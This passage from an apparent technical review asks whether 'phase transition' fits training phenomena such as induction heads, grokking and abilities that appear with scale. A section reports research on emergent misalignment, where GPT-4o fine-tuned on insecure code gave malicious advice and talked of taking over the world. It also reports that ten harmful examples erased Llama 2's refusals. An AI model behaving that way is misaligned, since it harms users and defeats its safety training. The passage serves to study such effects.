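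Chen and colleagues then retrained the models. Removing the most influential examples (at most 10 per cent of the data) delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect. The treated models eventually reached similar levels, so the examples mainly affect how fast the heads form. Influential examples from steps 1,000 to 1,100 or 1,900 to 2,000 also worked when moved to steps 1,400 to 1,500, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples.

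Chen and colleagues conclude that learning accumulates steadily until it reaches a critical threshold, when the phase transition occurs spontaneously. Their evidence supports the steady accumulation but can be explained without a threshold. In the product of three numbers, the data push in the same direction throughout training, and the effect becomes visible late because each number's growth depends on the other two.

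If nothing in particular triggers the change, the training set-up should be enough to predict when it comes. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula to the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form:

tokens = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, and with 512 such sequences about 410 million. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. This explains why published windows disagree. Aoyama and colleagues themselves give Olsson's window as 1 to 3 billion tokens and cite another study that found 64 million to 2 billion.

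The correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed values is less impressive than it looks. The researchers originally fitted the formula to the number of updates, then multiplied both sides by the number of tokens per update. Because that number ranges from about 500 to 2 million, even a mediocre formula for the number of updates would give a high correlation. The timing does, however, vary little between runs of the same set-up with different random seeds.

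In this study, induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer, whereas Muşat and colleagues proved that in a simplified task they take more time to form when lists are longer. The results are compatible because a longer stretch of real text also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, while a longer list in the simplified task only makes the right label harder to find.

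Aoyama and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably, and they later define a phase transition as any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric of interest. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" even more broadly, for qualitative shifts that need not be discontinuous. Neither usage implies anything about limits or critical points.

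One of Aoyama's experiments comes closer to the physical question because it varies properties of the data and examines the end result. The researchers trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it again. When 10 per cent of tokens were such repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 per cent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 per cent. This could be a threshold in the physicist's sense or a smooth change measured at widely spaced values. Distinguishing the two would take finer steps, several system sizes, and runs long enough to tell heads that never form from heads that form late.

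### Stages that the loss curve can hide

Following an induction head through training requires knowing what to measure. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a quantity that doesn't require this knowledge, the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how freely the weights can change without raising the loss.

Near a minimum, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value fill a volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight can change freely, so the region is a strip with area proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, a flat direction adds nothing, and a nearly flat one,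 as in a loss of w⁴, adds an amount in between. A low λ means that many directions leave the loss unchanged or nearly unchanged.

For a real network, the researchers estimate λ by running a noisy version of training that stays near the current weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The loss rises less when there are more directions in which the weights can move with little effect on it.

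Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, estimated λ throughout, and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model within each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
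| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, and λ fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant |

The two layers of the induction circuit were already exchanging information in the second stage, before the model's output or attention patterns showed any sign of induction.

Their other model, with about 50,000 weights, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its context. It provides the clearest example of a change that does not appear in the loss. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the model kept improving on typical problems but got worse on problems with unusually large inputs. Test loss measures performance on typical problems, so it could not show this decline. Over the same period, λ fell and many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero.

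The reason to expect stages comes from a theorem by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe about Bayesian inference, which gives every setting of the weights a probability based on the data. After n examples, the probability concentrates in the region where

F = nL + λ ln n

is lowest, ignoring smaller terms, where L is the region's loss per example. Suppose region 2 has a loss 0.01 lower than region 1 but a λ that is higher by 5. Region 1 is favoured until 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n, which happens at about 4,200 examples, and then the probability moves to region 2.

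In training, this is only an analogy. The theorem's n counts examples, not training steps, and ordinary training doesn't sample from the Bayesian distribution. Hoogland and colleagues say the general connection between the two is still not understood. λ also rises in the theorem's standard example, but it falls in several of their stages. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum, and they estimate it at weights that are still changing. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have so far matched changes in λ to known events only after training, and nobody has used it to predict an event. Hoogland and colleagues call their periods "developmental stages", which suits this evidence better than "phases" would.

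### Late generalisation in modular arithmetic

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on some of the entries in modular arithmetic tables, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks soon got every training entry right but stayed near chance on the rest. Much later in training, their accuracy on the unseen entries rose sharply. Power's group called this grokking.

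Neel Nanda and colleagues took a trained network apart in 2023 and found that it adds by means of trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face, and combines angles with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Angles wrap around after a full turn, as the sums do. Because Nanda's group knew the mechanism, they could define progress measures, quantities inside the network that change continuously as the mechanism forms. According to Barez and colleagues, these measures showed the trigonometric circuit growing gradually during the plateau, while accuracy on unseen examples was still flat. Accuracy jumped as the circuit took over from the memorised answers, which then disappeared from the network.

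A later explanation is that memorising the answers competes with a general method. The network learns the general method more slowly, but that method works with smaller weights. Training includes weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights to be smaller, so the general method eventually replaces memorisation. The explanation predicts that a network that has grokked will go back to memorising if its training continues on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

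So within one run, grokking is a gradual build-up with a late visible effect, much like the formation of an induction head. But finished networks compared across runs may also change abruptly with the amount of data, the weight decay or the noise. These are control parameters, so such a change could be a phase transition.

### A first-order transition in a limit

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived one mathematically. Their networks train with added noise until the weights reach equilibrium, so training time plays no role. The control parameters are the strength of the noise, the amount of data and the width of the network. In their first model, the correct output depends on the input only through one direction, and the order parameter Φ measures how far a neuron's weights point along it. The probability of a given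 Φ is proportional to

exp(−d S(Φ)),

where d is the number of inputs and the function S does not grow with d. Multiplying by d exaggerates every difference in S. If S is 0.1 higher at one value of Φ than at another, the odds between them are about 2.7 to 1 for d = 10 and over 3 million to 1 for d = 150.

When the noise is strong, S is lowest at Φ = 0, where a neuron has learned nothing about the relevant direction. At a critical noise level, S becomes as low at two points near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 as it is at 0. The transition is first-order because these points are far from 0 and a neuron has to jump to reach them.

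The network as a whole changes gradually. As some neurons specialise, the remaining error shrinks, which reduces the pressure on the others to specialise. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour under compression, where each droplet that forms relieves some of the pressure. The network therefore passes through a mixed state in which only some neurons have specialised. In their second model, which learns addition modulo 401, the error falls by 30 per cent during the mixed state.

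They also trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting with 700 hidden units, 3,000 examples and 150 inputs. As they scaled up all three together, the change became sharper and approached the predicted curve, which makes it a phase transition in the strict sense.

Rubin and colleagues' result is not quite a theorem about grokking, however. To solve the equations, they replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test performance. They report that networks with limited data do show this difference, along with the same internal change. But their theory describes equilibrium, so it can't explain why generalisation comes thousands of steps after memorisation.

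Later papers have blurred this distinction. Hong and Hong, for example, cite the result as showing that memorisation and generalisation exchange stability as training time increases, with hysteresis. But training time is not one of the control parameters, and an equilibrium can't show hysteresis because it doesn't depend on history.

### Does grokking sharpen with size?

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the usual size test to grokking, using width, data or computing power as the measure of size. It adds that the quantity that sharpens should not be accuracy itself. Several studies from 2026 try to meet this standard.

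*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) examines bursts in the training gradients and finds that the size of the largest burst grows with network size N as N^D. The exponent D rises from 0.90 before grokking to 1.20 afterwards. This difference is measurable, but D changes continuously during training. The study compares network sizes to calculate D, and this comparison doesn't show that the change in D gets sharper as networks grow. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) uses weight decay as the control parameter and compares networks with 0.82, 19 and 85 million weights. It compares them at only three values of weight decay, and the paper describes this scaling test as underpowered.

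Bi, Zhang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026). They trained small transformers on addition modulo p, using p as the system size and f, the share of the addition table in the training data, as the control parameter. They trained 50 networks for each combination of p and f. Their order parameter, m, compares the variation in a network's activations along the five strongest directions with the variation along all the others, so it is high when a few patterns dominate.

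As p increased from 53 to 251, the rise in m became steeper. They also calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote averages over the 50 networks. Near a phase transition, curves of U for different sizes should cross at a common point, and these crossed near f = 0.39. In a finer search with p up to 397, they crossed near 0.42 and closer together. Last, they measured how much m varied between networks and, like the particle physicists, compared the height of the peak across sizes. A power law without a ceiling fitted the peaks much better than a curve that levels off, as a crossover's would. For the six values of p in the finer search, its squared error was about 16 times smaller.

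Bi and colleagues conclude that their results strongly disfavour a smooth crossover. This is the best evidence that grokking in real networks has something in common with a phase transition, but two features of the experiment weaken it.

Every network trained for at most 40,000 steps, with 512 examples per step. At f = 0.4, that limit allows about 18,000 passes through the training data for p = 53, but only about 325 for p = 397. A network with large p that would have grokked later therefore counts as one that memorises. The boundary near f = 0.4 might only separate networks that grok sooner from those that grok later, and it could move if the networks trained for longer. The same problem arose for sampling temperature, where the apparent transition depends on the length of the text.

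The network also stayed the same size while p grew. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that its capacity would eventually become the bottleneck, so increasing p alone cannot lead to a meaningful infinite limit. Rubin and colleagues avoided this by scaling the network and the task together. The values of p also span less than a factor of eight, and a peak that levels off later could still look like a power law over that range.

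It is also unclear whether the transition would be first-order. The values of U at the largest sizes are weak evidence that it is, but if memorising and generalising networks coexisted at the boundary, the 50 networks should divide into two distinct groups, and they do not. To help decide, one could test for hysteresis by lowering f in small steps for networks that have grokked, then raising it again, and checking whether they lose the general method at a lower f than the one at which they regain it, even when each step lasts much longer.

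## Fine-tuning and sudden misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples chosen for a particular purpose. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice or talked about taking over the world in response to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the flawed code as teaching material.

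The rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's group selected after seeing interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still unclear why such narrow training has such broad effects.

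Some researchers also report that the change happens suddenly during fine-tuning, and they call it a phase transition. As with induction heads, the weights are the state and the training step is time, so a sudden change within one run doesn't require a bifurcation.

### One direction in each adapted matrix

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Edward Turner and colleagues in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to some of its matrices. In the smallest version, with rank 1, a matrix W becomes

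W + s·b·aᵀ,

where a and b are vectors that training adjusts and s is a fixed scale. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, but a and b together contain only 10,000. Whatever the input, the addition can only push the matrix's output along the single direction b.

Turner's group found that even a rank-1 addition can make a model broadly misaligned. They also reported that the vectors changed direction within a narrow window of training steps, with a peak in gradient size and a matching change in behaviour.

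One finds such a window by comparing a vector's position at step t with its positions a few steps earlier and later. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which follows the same method, uses five steps and computes the cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t). The cosine is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the vector turns back on itself.

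Noise can also raise the cosine. The cosine is about 0 for a random walk, but it averages +0.5 for a vector that jitters randomly around a resting point, because both differences start from the same displaced point. Rao and colleagues therefore leave out steps where the vector barely moved.

Even a real sharp turn in the weights fits a path passing close to a saddle point at least as well as it fits a phase transition. Such a path arrives along one direction and leaves along another, so the cosine rises from −1 to about 0 and then falls again.

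Behaviour is harder to measure. In the usual test, the model answers eight harmless questions many times each, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

A cut-off like this can make a gradual change look sudden. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives both kinds of measurement for a model that researchers steered, with increasing strength, along a direction linked to misaligned behaviour:

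| Steering strength | Average alignment score | Answers counted as misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 91 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 80 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 62 | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 39 | 45.4% |

Steering equally hard in a random direction produced no misaligned answers at any of these strengths. The average score had already fallen by 14 points when only about one answer in 18 counted as misaligned. The answers that didn't count as misaligned also got worse. Even if every misaligned answer at strength 0.30 had scored zero, the others would have averaged only about 71, well below the original 94. These results come from steering, not training, but measuring only the share of misaligned answers during fine-tuning could hide the same gradual decline.

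### What else changes, and when

Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, who had developed the change-detection method for sampling temperature, applied a similar approach to fine-tuning in August 2025. Their paper, *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment*, measures how much the distribution of a model's answers changes during training. To find out what changed, they wrote order parameters in plain English, such as whether an answer is aligned or wordy, and had a language model score the answers. They could then calculate how much of the total change each description captured.

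Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total change and changed last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Alignment is a poor order parameter for the transition as a whole, since most of the change was in other things. The misalignment can still be important despite its small share. Suppose fine-tuning makes every answer shorter and one answer in ten harmful. You could then always tell from its length which version of the model wrote an answer, while knowing whether it was harmful would improve your guesses only from 50 to 55 per cent correct.

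Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed after the gradient's size peaked. Under plain gradient descent, the weights move fastest when the gradient is largest. A behaviour that appears only once most of that movement is complete will therefore appear after the peak, so the peak does not mark when the behaviour changed.

Schreiber and Goldstein studied the timing of misalignment in a wider range of models. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two random seeds. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion weights, met this standard with both seeds, while three others met it with one.

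In one DeepSeek run, the gap between the two versions stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then widened sharply. By then the model had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task, which was also the average across the seven affected runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long and stopping early usually prevents it.

However, they date the onset by the last checkpoint without a statistically significant gap. A gap that grows steadily from the first step will also be too small to detect at first, so a late onset is not evidence of a sudden one. The timing also depends on the data. When they trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after only 39 per cent of the task progress. Medical advice is closer than code to the test questions about harm, so the wider misbehaviour lagged less behind learning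 the task.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same order, with flaws in code appearing slightly before the broader misbehaviour.

Misalignment looks less abrupt when plotted against training loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on various kinds of bad advice and code. In most cases, each halving of the loss added roughly the same amount of misalignment. This may also explain why misalignment can grow after a model seems to have learned its task, since the loss can keep falling when the task score has little room left to improve.

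None of these experiments shows that the change becomes sharper as models get larger, as a phase transition requires. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), but a severe change can still be gradual. To test for sharpening, one would train models of increasing size on the same data and measure how much of the training run the change takes up.

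### The attempt to repeat the result

Rao and colleagues challenged the sudden transition directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some models received risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, while others received safe, then risky, then safe answers. They used both a rank-1 and a rank-32 addition, and tested behaviour every 25 steps.

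In one study, fine-tuning on risky answers reproduced emergent misalignment. Five training steps with 40 safe examples removed most of it, and a second round of risky answers did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, this rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky answers could make recovered models misaligned again.

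Controlling for length therefore weakened the evidence for realignment but not for the original misalignment. Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers but did not vary the length of the risky ones, so it's still unclear how much answer length contributes to the original misalignment. They accept that the effect exists but conclude that it is brittle.

Their evidence against the sudden transition is more mixed. In the first round of risky training, the rank-1 vectors turned sharply at about step 200. The researchers found no matching change in behaviour and dismissed as spurious a small peak in gradient size at about the same step. In later rounds, the cosine rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

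But the behaviour scores they cite for this comparison come from the rank-32 model, while the turn at step 200 comes from the rank-1 model, and the two models could have changed at different times. The later rounds are also a weak test, because the vectors no longer start from an untrained state and may not need to turn again. A fairer test of what Turner's group reported would measure the turn and the average alignment score at every checkpoint of the same rank-1 run, with several random seeds.

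A turn in the weights during fine-tuning seems repeatable so far, but its link with behaviour does not. This is too little evidence for a phase transition, and the inconsistent link makes the turn an unreliable warning sign of misalignment.

### Does training remember its path?

Hysteresis is a stronger prediction than suddenness, because it requires the outcome to depend on history even when the final setting is the same. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, claims to have found it in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. If g is how much training has raised the log odds of the preferred answer over the other, the loss for one pair is

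−ln[1/(1 + exp(−βg))].

The control parameter is β. The loss is small once βg reaches about 3, so g must reach about 300 when β is 0.01 but only 150 when β is 0.02. A larger β can therefore make the loss small with less change to the model. Pollanen nevertheless treats a larger β as stronger pressure to change, though a later passage in the paper suggests that it may limit how much the model changes.

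Pollanen first trained three models with about 7 billion weights at 13 values of β, starting afresh each time. Only Mistral-7B seemed to change sharply. Its score on three logic problems was above zero at β = 0.008, below zero at 0.009, and above zero again at 0.010 and 0.012. Chance could produce jumps this large. The score fell by 0.22 between the first two values, from 0.16 to −0.06. Repeated runs at a nearby setting had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so two such runs would typically differ by about 0.18. A smooth rise and fall plus noise fits the results just as well.

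For the hysteresis test, Pollanen trained Mistral along two routes, with five seeds each. One route used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. The second route ended with worse scores:

| Skill | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.02 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.11 |

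Training on the second route also lasted twice as long, and there was no 400-step run at β = 0.01 for comparison, so the extra training alone could have caused the damage. Pollanen also approached 0.01 only from above, so the experiment doesn't show a separate branch for each direction.

Even with equal lengths of training, a difference after 200 steps might just mean that the weights had not settled. Suppose each training step closes 0.5 per cent of the remaining distance to a single resting point. After 200 steps, 37 per cent of any initial difference would remain, even though there is only one attractor and no hysteresis. Training for much longer at the final setting would show whether the difference came from hysteresis or slow convergence.

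*Capability Traps in DPO*, a conference summary of what appears to be the same project, reports lasting damage to mathematics and formatting but does not mention lasting damage to logic. Pollanen says the physical terms are only an organising framework, and that "hysteresis" means the path affected the final result. The experiment may have found a real effect of that kind, but it has not passed the test that "hysteresis" implies in physics.

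Researchers could also study emergent misalignment by slowly raising and then lowering a control parameter, the share of harmful examples in the training data, while keeping the answers matched for length.

### Two meanings of "basin"

Researchers who study fine-tuning also use "basin" for a region of weight settings in which a model behaves much the same. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models and counted how often the altered models failed to refuse harmful requests. Small changes made almost no difference, but beyond a certain size, safety collapsed almost in a single step.

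*AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin as the set of weight changes along two random directions, up to a chosen size, for which the rate of harmful answers stays below a chosen threshold. This definition identifies small changes that leave the model safe, but it contains no update rule, so it doesn't show that further training would reverse those changes, as it would near an attractor.

A model can be at the centre of its safety basin and still be in the basin of attraction of an unsafe point. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and is safe whenever w is between −1 and 1. If the loss on harmful data is ½(w − 2)² and the step size is 0.3, a model that starts at w = 0 moves to 0.6 and then to 1.02, which is already unsafe. Under this training rule, w = 0 is in the basin of attraction of w = 2.

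When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten harmful examples for five rounds, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 0.2 to 85 per cent. With 100 harmful examples, the share reached 95 per cent, but adding 100 safe examples kept it at 0.2 per cent. The safe examples changed the loss and therefore the direction in which training moved the weights. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside the basin. This is nearly true by definition, because the basin is the region where the model is safe.

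Why do ten examples do what large random changes cannot? Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, searched for the most damaging direction and found a cliff: even a short move destroyed all the abilities they tested. They also give a guarantee for movement in any direction. If a model's average score under random noise is p, and training moves the weights by a distance D, the new average is at least

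Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where σ is the size of the noise in each weight and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guarantee then falls to 0.5 at a distance of only 0.004. Random noise of the same strength moves the 7 billion weights a total distance of about 250, some 65,000 times as far, but it spreads that movement over billions of directions and shifts the model by only about 0.003 along any particular one. Random tests can therefore find a wide basin even if there is a cliff very close by.

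The basin's sharp edge also depends on the scoring. Chen and colleagues saw it mainly when they scored each answer as right or wrong, while measures based on answer probabilities changed smoothly. They argue that the basin is more than an effect of the scoring, because the model's wording often changed inside the basin while its final answers stayed correct.

Safety basins are still useful for predicting how well a model will withstand ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues widened a small GPT-2 model's basins by adding random noise to its weights during training, and the model then lost less of its earlier ability when fine-tuned. They also found that basins widen as models get larger and as training continues.

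Only training experiments can show which solutions training tends to reach. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model away from broad misalignment by repeatedly raising and lowering the step size while fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. Varying the step size this way can move the weights from one region to another, but no schedule produced clearly better behaviour at the same or a lower training loss. *Follow the Gradient* cites related work in which models trained on different harmful data converged on a shared representation of general misalignment. In that work, the broad solution was more stable and had a lower loss than one confined to the task.

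These results suggest that broad misalignment has a large basin of attraction under this kind of training, though Zhang and colleagues note that their runs may have ended at different minima that all produce misalignment. A direct test would be to move a broadly misaligned model's weights part of the way towards a narrow solution and continue the same fine-tuning. If the model returned to broad misalignment from most such starting points, the term "basin" would be accurate in its dynamical sense.

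## Abilities that appear with scale

Induction heads and grokking appear suddenly while a single network trains. Researchers also report sudden changes between separate models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In the typical plot, models up to a certain size score no better than random guessing, and larger ones score well above it.

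GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer scored no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The threshold depends on more than size. On parts of MMLU, Chinchilla passed it with 70 billion weights and Gopher with 280 billion, although training them took similar amounts of computation.

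Wei and colleagues call the change a phase transition, by which they mean a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. This definition concerns prediction and involves no limit or singularity. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, describes the phase transition here as more than a metaphor and credits Wei and colleagues with making the idea rigorous. But if the number of weights is the control parameter, their plots contain no finite-size test, and neither does the evidence for the transition that Sun and Haghighat place near 7 billion weights.

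### When every token has to be right

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these jumps come mainly from the scoring. Many tests give credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all ten tokens of an answer right with probability p¹⁰:

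| Accuracy per token | All ten tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but lifts the score only from 0.1 to 11 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude the model had learned almost nothing.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a typical jump in accuracy on three-digit addition, from 1 per cent with 6 billion weights to 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. If three digits must all be right, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. Accuracy per digit therefore rose by about 0.19 for each doubling of size between 6 and 13 billion weights, but by only about 0.13 between 13 and 175 billion, where the overall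 score seems to jump.

The formula also shows what happens as answers get longer. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights N. An answer of L tokens is then completely right with probability

exp(−L(N/c)^(−a)) = exp(−(N/(cL^(1/a)))^(−a)),

where c and a are positive constants. The right-hand side is the curve for a single token with c replaced by cL^(1/a). Longer answers therefore shift the curve towards larger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic scale. If a is 1, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes a 22-fold increase in N, whether the answer has one token or a thousand. With answer length as the size of the system, this change would fail the finite-size test.

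Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors aren't independent, but GPT-3 models behaved much as the formula predicts when they multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On the longer answers, exact accuracy jumped in larger models, while the number of token edits needed to correct the same answers fell smoothly. Testing on more questions also showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. A model with an accuracy of 0.1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a small test can make a weak ability look absent.

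"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92 per cent appeared under two ways of scoring: exact match, and whether the model ranks the correct option first. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores. Rescoring the same models gives better evidence. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

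Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even among models that scored near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because it doesn't predict the size at which the score will rise.

The steep rise in correct answers is real even if progress per token is smooth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of measure also depends on what counts as mastering the task. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a user who needs correct sums will notice the steep rise. Schaeffer and colleagues show that such a rise can occur without any sudden change inside the models.

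### A threshold in training loss

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. One reply to the critique is to compare models by training loss instead of size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same test scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

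On eight of twelve tests, scores rose as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance for models of every size until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. For a fixed amount of data, loss falls smoothly as model size increases, so a threshold in loss also appears as a threshold in size.

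Continuous scoring did not remove the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

and the models did no better than this before the threshold. A model can approach 0.75 simply by becoming less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues did not apply continuous scores to the mathematics problems, so the need to get every token right could still explain the delay there.

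The experiment by Du and colleagues comes close to a finite-size test, with loss as the control parameter and the number of weights as the size. If the bend at a loss of 2.2 were a phase transition, it should become sharper as models grow from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, but models of different sizes followed the same curve. They were not looking for sharpening and tested the models only once every 43 billion tokens, so they could have missed a small difference. Still, the shared curve is evidence for a crossover rather than a phase transition.

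*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a toy task. Larger models learned to recall earlier patterns after fewer training examples, but models of most sizes did so at about the same loss. The threshold loss can't be applied to other models, because loss also depends on the training text and how the tokenizer divides it.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

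Most plots of ability against size show one trained model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. In one experiment, the networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not.

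The most common score jumped at a particular width or depth, but the share of runs that reached 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs both grew gradually with size. The one exception was an abrupt step in the share between two and three layers.

Suppose a successful training run scores 90 per cent and a failed one 5 per cent, and the chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive model sizes. The average score rises in equal steps, from 13.5 to 81.5 per cent. But if we train only one model per size, 57 per cent of the plots will show a single clean jump, and its position will vary from plot to plot. Most of the others will go up and down.

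Successful and failed runs still formed two distinct groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover these jumps. But the results also count against treating the size at which a jump appears as the size a model needs. Networks with two attention heads per layer sometimes learned the addition task, though they were well below the size at which most runs succeeded. It was only below such a minimum size that every run failed.

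Because training large models hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. They reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or higher. A model with 1.5 billion weights already did so with 10 per cent MMLU questions.

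A score near zero on four-option questions means the model failed to name any option, so the split in this experiment is mainly between runs that learned the answer format and runs that did not. This may not explain the threshold Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

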